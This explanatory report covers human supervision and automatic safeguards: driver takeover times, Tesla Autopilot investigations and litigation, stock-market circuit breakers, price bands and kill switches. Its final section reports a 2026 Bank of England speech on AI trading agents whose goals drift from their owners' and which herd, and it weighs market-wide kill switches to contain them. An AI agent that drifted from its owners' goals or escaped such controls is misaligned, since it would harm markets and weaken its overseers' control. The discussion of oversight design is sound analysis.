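To stop a system after an alarm, someone has to notice the alarm, believe it and know what to switch off. Knight's staff did not act on the warning emails, and Citigroup's trader dismissed a list of warnings without reading most of it. Bainbridge recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", because people can't watch for rare events, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She considered manual shutdown suitable only if the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, so failures that take seconds need an automatic response.

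### How long drivers take to regain control

Many experiments have tested how quickly people respond when a car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

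*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combines results from 129 studies. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to resume control, during which a car at 65 mph covers about 260 feet. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Almost all of this research used simulators. Martens (2020) counts 124 studies in simulators, three on roads and two on test tracks. Liang and colleagues calculated a much shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The real cars probably had test drivers whose job was to watch the road, while many simulator volunteers were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone. The shorter average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that simulators exaggerate how long drivers take.

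Some drivers are also much slower than the average. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would take about 8 seconds, more than the 7 that researchers commonly allow. These drivers faced no urgent danger, so some may have taken their time.

After touching the wheel, a driver still needs time to take over safely. From ten studies, Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended warning time exceeded the driver's reaction time by an average of 6 seconds. With an average reaction time of 2.65 seconds, a car should warn the driver almost 9 seconds before it reaches the problem. At 45 mph, it travels about 570 feet in that time, but Uber's radar first detected the woman in Tempe at about 350 feet. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

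Drivers who take over quickly can also drive poorly afterward. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis analyzed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Haste may explain this, but so may the emergencies that made drivers hurry.

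The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on urgency. Zhang and colleagues found shorter takeover times in urgent situations, while Sekadakis and Yannis linked urgent requests to takeover times about 37% longer. Sekadakis and Yannis also found faster takeovers in heavier traffic, but in one simulator experiment cited by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without a distracting task took 3.52 seconds in dense traffic and 2.58 seconds in light traffic. Engineers therefore can't safely use a single takeover time from this research in every car.

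Findings on alerts are much more consistent. Sekadakis and Yannis found that alerts were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter. By that ratio, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds after an alert would need nearly 8 without one. This is a crude estimate, but it shows why errors that the system doesn't detect are so dangerous, since the driver gets no alert.

### Attention over a month of driving

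IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed drivers in real cars for several weeks to find out whether they keep watching a system that usually works. In the first study, 20 volunteers drove either a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and steering, or a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Using Vehicle Safety Assistance Tech Lose Focus on the Road* (2020) and IIHS.

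The two groups were equally attentive at first. In CleanTechnica's *IIHS* (2020), researcher Ian Reagan says that after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

Automating speed alone did not have this effect. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that the Volvo drivers were less likely to be disengaged when using cruise control than when driving manually. This suggests that having to steer keeps people attentive, but once the ten Volvo drivers knew both systems, only four used cruise control by itself, and they rarely did.

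*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a later study of 29 drivers who also used Pilot Assist, compares their first two weeks with the next two. Two of the three groups became more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free. The third was highly distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Growing trust therefore can't fully explain that group's inattention.

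Reminders to pay attention had a limited effect in another IIHS study. Fourteen people new to such systems drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, according to Electronics360, or about one every three miles. In about half the cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect it.

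Malay Mail (2024) reported that drivers responded to the attention reminders in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. That mostly prevented a stronger warning, but they still spent a larger share of the time around the alerts disengaged. IIHS president David Harkey said drivers trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

These were small groups, and the researchers measured distraction, not crashes. In a survey for AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported more unrelated activities as they gained experience, but also said they were less likely to use the automation in riskier road conditions. If their reports are accurate, some of the lost attention adds little risk.

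### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, provides evidence on a much larger scale. NHTSA began investigating it after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and closed the case in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
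|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Set aside as unclear, another vehicle's fault or unrelated to Autopilot | 377 | 15 |
| All | 956 | 29 |

Investigators had enough data from 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments, and for ten seconds or more in 19. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

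The drivers mostly didn't use that time. In 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, they braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet NHTSA found that drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged. Like the volunteers in the IIHS study, they could satisfy the monitoring system without watching the road.

The crashes after accidental override had a different cause. A driver who pushed hard enough on the wheel switched off automatic steering but not cruise control, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The drivers apparently believed that the car was still steering.

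NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring of drivers with few restrictions on where they could use it. The agency also criticized the name, which suggests that the driver isn't in control. In its closing summary, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

The investigation established that many drivers had time to prevent a crash and didn't react, but the figures can't be used to work out how often drivers fail as supervisors. The 82% describes only failures, because a driver who brakes in time has no crash to report. The total number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

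### The recall and its results

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA describes in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of a lever, and also makes an accidental override switch off cruise control
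- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in some models

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But on the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, after identifying 20 crashes of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Nine were frontal collisions, six involved slippery roads and five followed an accidental override.

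When something covered the camera that watches the driver, NHTSA's test drivers found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent confusion about who was steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

The crash count is harder to interpret. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had identified 216 crashes of the same three types, about 18 a month. The count for the four and a half months after the recall was 20, fewer than five a month. This drop may not be real, because the newer count was preliminary and included only cars that already had the update, and reports can arrive late. Even a real drop wouldn't show that drivers had become more attentive, because Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion yet.

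### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2026). This was the first federal jury verdict about such a crash. McGee had already settled with the victims' side.

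Tesla argues that McGee was entirely to blame and that the car was not defective, saying carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". According to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*, the company has long said that Autopilot doesn't make a car autonomous and is for fully attentive drivers who are ready to take over.

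The jury accepted part of this and put most of the responsibility on the driver. A driver who searches the floor for a phone at 62 mph is reckless with or without automation. But Tesla wrote in its 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". If a company can foresee that some drivers will stop watching, warning those drivers does little to protect people beside the road, who never received the warning.

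Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. Tesla's 33% share of legal responsibility doesn't measure how much Autopilot contributed to the crash.

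### Where supervisors help

There are few records of supervisors catching errors in time. The 1,143 takeovers in manufacturers' cars show that people step in, but not how many of those situations would have ended badly without intervention. The Citigroup case is a clearer example because the trader who made the error also stopped it.

People are also much better at some supervisory work than at watching for rare events. Bainbridge concluded that humans can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. A remote assistant advising a parked robotaxi can take a minute to think if the car sends enough information and can safely stay where it is, but a driver at 65 mph doesn't have that time and can't leave the car where it is.

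Better alerts can save some time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the car also vibrated. At 65 mph, a car travels about 50 feet in that extra half second, though response times varied between drivers by more than half a second.

Cameras that track a driver's eyes address the main weakness of steering-wheel sensors, which detect hands but not attention. Liang and colleagues rate gaze as a strong predictor of slow responses, but note that poor light or an obstruction can interfere with the camera. Monitoring can only detect that a driver has looked away, so the car still has to get the driver's attention back before the next hazard, or slow down.

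Another approach is to leave the driver something to do. Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, while the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and then resumed it. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers accustomed to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations than drivers whose systems share the steering. The two groups drove different cars and may have differed in other ways, and willingness to steer doesn't necessarily prevent crashes. Still, the result is consistent with the Volvo study, where drivers stayed attentive as long as they had to steer.

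## Automatic halts, price limits and kill switches

Some failures grow too quickly for a supervisor to stop, so exchanges, brokers and software companies also use automatic limits. The evidence is best for trading halts, because exchanges record prices before and after them. There is much less evidence on limits that block a single firm's orders or prices, because their successes rarely become public.

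### Market-wide halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts, also called circuit breakers, in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day. The fullest account of how they work is the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms. Under the rules it describes, the exchanges act when the S&P 500 index has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close:

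| Fall in the S&P 500 | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops again on the same terms |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A central data processor receives the index's value every second. When the index has fallen far enough, the processor sends a message and the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The halt gives buyers time to arrive but doesn't oblige anyone to buy. After 15 minutes, auctions set the prices at which trading resumes.

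The exchanges have had trouble choosing how far the market must fall before trading halts. The first threshold was a 250-point fall in the Dow, which was 12% in 1988 but a smaller percentage as the index rose. They had raised it to 350 points by October 27, 1997, when a fall of that size was only 4.5% and stopped trading for half an hour. A further fall then closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the threshold was much too low and found little evidence that buyers had run out. The exchanges raised it to 10%, so the 2010 flash crash, in which the Dow fell about 9%, did not trigger a halt. They then lowered it to the present 7%.

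### Price bands for single shares

After the flash crash, US exchanges also adopted Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that prevents trades in a share at prices too far from its recent average. The website of the LULD Plan gives the example of a large company's share that closed at $25.00:

1. The first reference price of the day is normally the opening price, here also $25.00. After that it is the average price over the previous five minutes, but it changes only if the new average is at least 1% away.
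2. For most of the day, the bands for such a share are 5% above and below the reference price, so trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25.
3. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel all the offers at that price.
4. If some offers remain, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which it can extend by another five.

The bands move with the share's five-minute average price. If that average gradually falls to $24.00, the bands become $22.80 and $25.20. A share can therefore still reach any price, but not in one jump. With a 5% band, Accenture's shares could not have fallen from $40 to a penny in 2010, because trading would have paused at $38.

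Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, compared the price bands with the simpler single-share halts that US exchanges used between 2010 and 2013. Under the bands, pauses became rarer in large companies' shares but more common in small companies' shares. Prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses came from a brief shortage of orders rather than news. But the SEC economists found no overall drop in cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for trades at plainly mistaken prices.

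### August 24, 2015

The bands were tested hardest one morning after a sell-off in Asia. SEC staff described that morning in a research note whose opening appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below its previous close and was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., but by 9:40 it had climbed back above its opening price.

The bands triggered 1,278 pauses that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three pauses per product.

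Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but that morning arbitrageurs often could not reliably value those holdings. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it listed. Pauses in a fund's trading also prevented anyone from buying it at its depressed price.

The rules for reopening made this worse. NYSE Arca, an exchange that specializes in funds, let a fund's price move only within a narrow range after a pause, so a fund that had fallen much too far could not recover in one step. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says* reported that SEC staff thought this limit had slowed the rebound and might have caused more pauses. ICI, the fund industry's association, noted that some pauses came within a minute of reopening.

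However, the pauses did respond to a real shortage of buyers. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds whose order books had thinned most were five times as likely to pause as those whose books had thinned least. They measured the thinning in the first minute of trading, so the pauses are unlikely to have caused much of it. A fund's size made no consistent difference to its likelihood of pausing.

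The market-wide halt did not trigger because the official index lagged behind the market. For each stock that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, the index used the previous day's closing price. If half the index by value is down 10% and the other half has not opened, the index shows a fall of 5%. On August 24 it never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, although at current prices the shares in SPY had lost as much as 8%. A halt might have done little good, since prices recovered within minutes, but the same lag could delay the response to a fall that kept going.

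Later changes addressed part of the problem. Under rules described in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), a pause lasts until the share's main exchange reopens trading, and no other exchange may resume without new price bands.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide halt on January 1, 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index, up or down, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Both limits took effect on two of the first four trading days:

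| | January 4 | January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

By the end of January 7, share prices had fallen 12% from their December 31 level in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. The regulator suspended the automatic halt rule that evening. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

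When trading resumed after the first halt, the index was only two percentage points from the level that would close the market. Shareholders who might need cash that day had a reason to sell at once, even at a poor price, and each sale brought the closure nearer. Economists call this feedback loop, which the safeguard itself creates, the magnet effect.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second records of Chinese share index futures. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, but ordinary price falls did not, and volatility stayed about the same. The economists found no such pattern in a comparison period before the halt existed. Traders also wanted to trade more as a limit approached, but the supply of standing orders did not grow to match.

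Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, likewise found that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility. But both studies depend on the same two days of falling prices, so the effect of the limits is hard to separate from whatever else frightened investors that week.

### Four halts in March 2020

US market-wide halts had taken effect on only one day before the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, they did so on four days within a week and a half. The percentages show how far the S&P 500 was below the previous day's close:

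| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without harm. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and second-to-second price swings became smaller. The index fell further after all four halts, but they are meant to keep trading orderly, not to hold prices up.

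The report cannot show that trading would have been less orderly without the halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen disagrees with the exchanges, saying there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold and that the market would probably have coped without a halt.

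### Does a nearby limit attract prices?

The working group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On March 11, the index fell 6.1% without going on to 7%. On the days with halts, it settled at levels unrelated to either limit. This is weak evidence, because where prices settle after a halt doesn't show whether fear of the halt sped up the fall before it. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to react to the approaching limit.

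Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reached the opposite conclusion. They modeled a market with and without a halt. In the model, investors who fear being stuck with their shares demand a lower price to hold them, so volatility rises as the market nears the limit. They found the same pattern in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, with heavier trading and more frequent sharp falls near the limit. However, a market close to the limit has already dropped a long way, and large drops make prices volatile even without a limit.

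Shorter halts in single shares seem to have no such magnet effect. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as the limit approached. When shares were falling, prices even turned back up before the interruption. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reported that US traders also held back just before the March 2020 halts, though its members have an interest in that result.

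How long a halt locks investors in may explain much of the disagreement. Few investors will sell at a bad price to avoid a pause of several minutes, but many might do so to avoid being stuck overnight. China closed its market for the rest of the day at a threshold only two percentage points below the one that triggered a pause. The US market also closes for the day at its 20% limit, but it has never come near that limit, so its record doesn't show how investors would react.

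Chen recommends basing thresholds on how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports part of this advice. In its mathematical model, a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

South Korea has recently had far more trading halts than the United States. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, has been down 8% for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). This happened on July 28, 2026, and again the next day, which The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted as the eighth halt of the year. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes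 another on October 15. Halts this frequent interrupt a good deal of ordinary trading, and the one on July 28 didn't end the selling.

### Blocking orders before they reach the market

A trading halt takes effect only after prices have moved, but the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must set credit or capital limits in advance and block any order that would exceed them. It must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

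The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, are more specific. Firms must have price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price, and caps on the size and value of each order and on the number of messages a program sends. Another required control disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange.

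A limit on each order is not enough by itself. A program with a limit of $1 million per order can send 100 orders of $900,000 in a second and commit $90 million without breaking the limit. A cumulative limit of $50 million would block the 56th order. Knight Capital lacked a working cumulative limit.

Regulators mostly let firms choose the thresholds for their controls, so a firm can have every required control and still set them too loosely, as Citigroup did. A kill switch can't reverse trades already made. The firm still holds whatever it bought, and a program that sells it all at once may cause prices to fall further, as forced sales did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

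### Floors and ceilings for prices

The equivalent for a repricing bot takes one line:

price charged = the lower of the ceiling and (the higher of the floor and the rule's price)

If bordeebook had set a $200 ceiling for the fly book, its price would have stopped there and profnath's would have settled at $199.66, even though profnath had no ceiling. In a two-seller loop, a limit on either seller's price is enough to stop the climb. Similarly, one seller's price floor stops a downward spiral between two bots, because the other has no lower price to undercut.

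A price limit has to keep working when the rest of the software fails. In the penny-price fault of 2014, the program that was supposed to apply the sellers' minimum prices ignored them. A separate check by the marketplace, such as holding back any price at least 90% below the previous day's, could have caught the error. It would also hold back some genuine clearance sales until the seller confirmed them.

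Sellers also have to keep their limits up to date. A price floor of £10 protects a shop that pays £8 for its stock, but not after its supplier raises the price to £12.

### Why a car can't simply stop

When an exchange halts trading, every trader in that market stops at once and keeps what they own, but a car that stops is still surrounded by moving traffic. On a freeway, a driver approaching it at 65 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 440 feet to stop. On a narrow street, a stopped car can delay an ambulance.

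The safe response therefore depends on where the car is and what has just happened:

| Situation | Safer response |
|---|---|
| The car may have hit a person | Stay still until someone has checked |
| A fault develops in a freeway lane | Reach the shoulder, if the car can still steer safely |
| The car is on a railway crossing | Clear the tracks before stopping |
| An ambulance is approaching from behind | Move out of its way |

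A self-driving car's software can choose the right safety response only if it has interpreted its surroundings correctly, and it may have failed to do that. Cruise's car pulled over as a safety response, but its software had misidentified the situation. A trading halt is simpler because the exchange's computer only has to detect that an index has fallen 7%.

Engineers can make the choice easier by designing each car to keep enough braking and steering in reserve to reach a safe place after a fault, and to avoid roads that have no such place. Ordering a whole fleet to stop at once could block a city's intersections, as happened on a smaller scale during the San Francisco power cut. Refusing new trips and letting each car finish its current one is usually safer, unless the fault makes driving dangerous.

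### Breeden's case for market-wide guardrails

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question of a kill switch for AI trading in her speech *Agents of change*, given at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal on June 30, 2026. She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could amplify price swings, especially if their goals have drifted from the ones their owners set.

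Breeden argues that regulators need to know whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what autonomous agents do together. Current rules were not written with such agents in mind, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action they take.

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features make agents herd. Breeden suggests that this work could also examine making markets more resilient, building public policy goals into the agents' objectives, and adding guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that could "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Breeden asks whether such guardrails are needed but does not propose a design. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a change of position after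 officials had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

There is a strong case for market-wide controls when the danger comes from many firms at once. Each firm's agents could stay within their own limits, and their combined selling could still overwhelm the market. No firm can see the total, but an exchange can see at least the orders that reach it.

A switch that stopped only AI agents could backfire, however, because some of them may be supplying liquidity. In a simple model where the fall in price equals the amount sold divided by the depth of standing offers to buy, switching off the agents changes the fall by this factor:

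(1 − s) / (1 − b)

Here, s is the agents' share of the selling and b is their share of the offers to buy. If they account for 50% of the selling and 30% of the offers, the fall shrinks by about 29%. If those percentages are reversed, it grows by 40%. A regulator would need to know both figures within minutes, and exchanges often can't tell which orders come from AI agents.

Stopping everyone avoids that problem but does more harm. Investors who need cash can't sell, and a firm that has completed only half of a protective trade stays exposed to the risk it was trying to reduce. False alarms would cause this harm without any benefit. A less sensitive trigger causes fewer false alarms but acts later.

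It's also unclear who would press the switch. Existing market-wide halts trigger automatically when prices fall past a published threshold, but a price fall alone doesn't show whether faulty AI caused it. An official who waited for a diagnosis would probably be too late, because the steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted only a few minutes and investigators took months to explain it. But acting on suspicion might mean halting trading when prices were falling for good reason, in response to bad news.

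Halting trading across several markets takes time, even when everyone expects the halt. In March 2020, exchanges and regulators were already on a conference call before each halt began. CME Group still had to stop its share index futures manually, about a minute after share trading stopped, and around 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. A kill switch for AI agents would have to reach exchanges in several countries, and the Bank of England has authority only in the UK.
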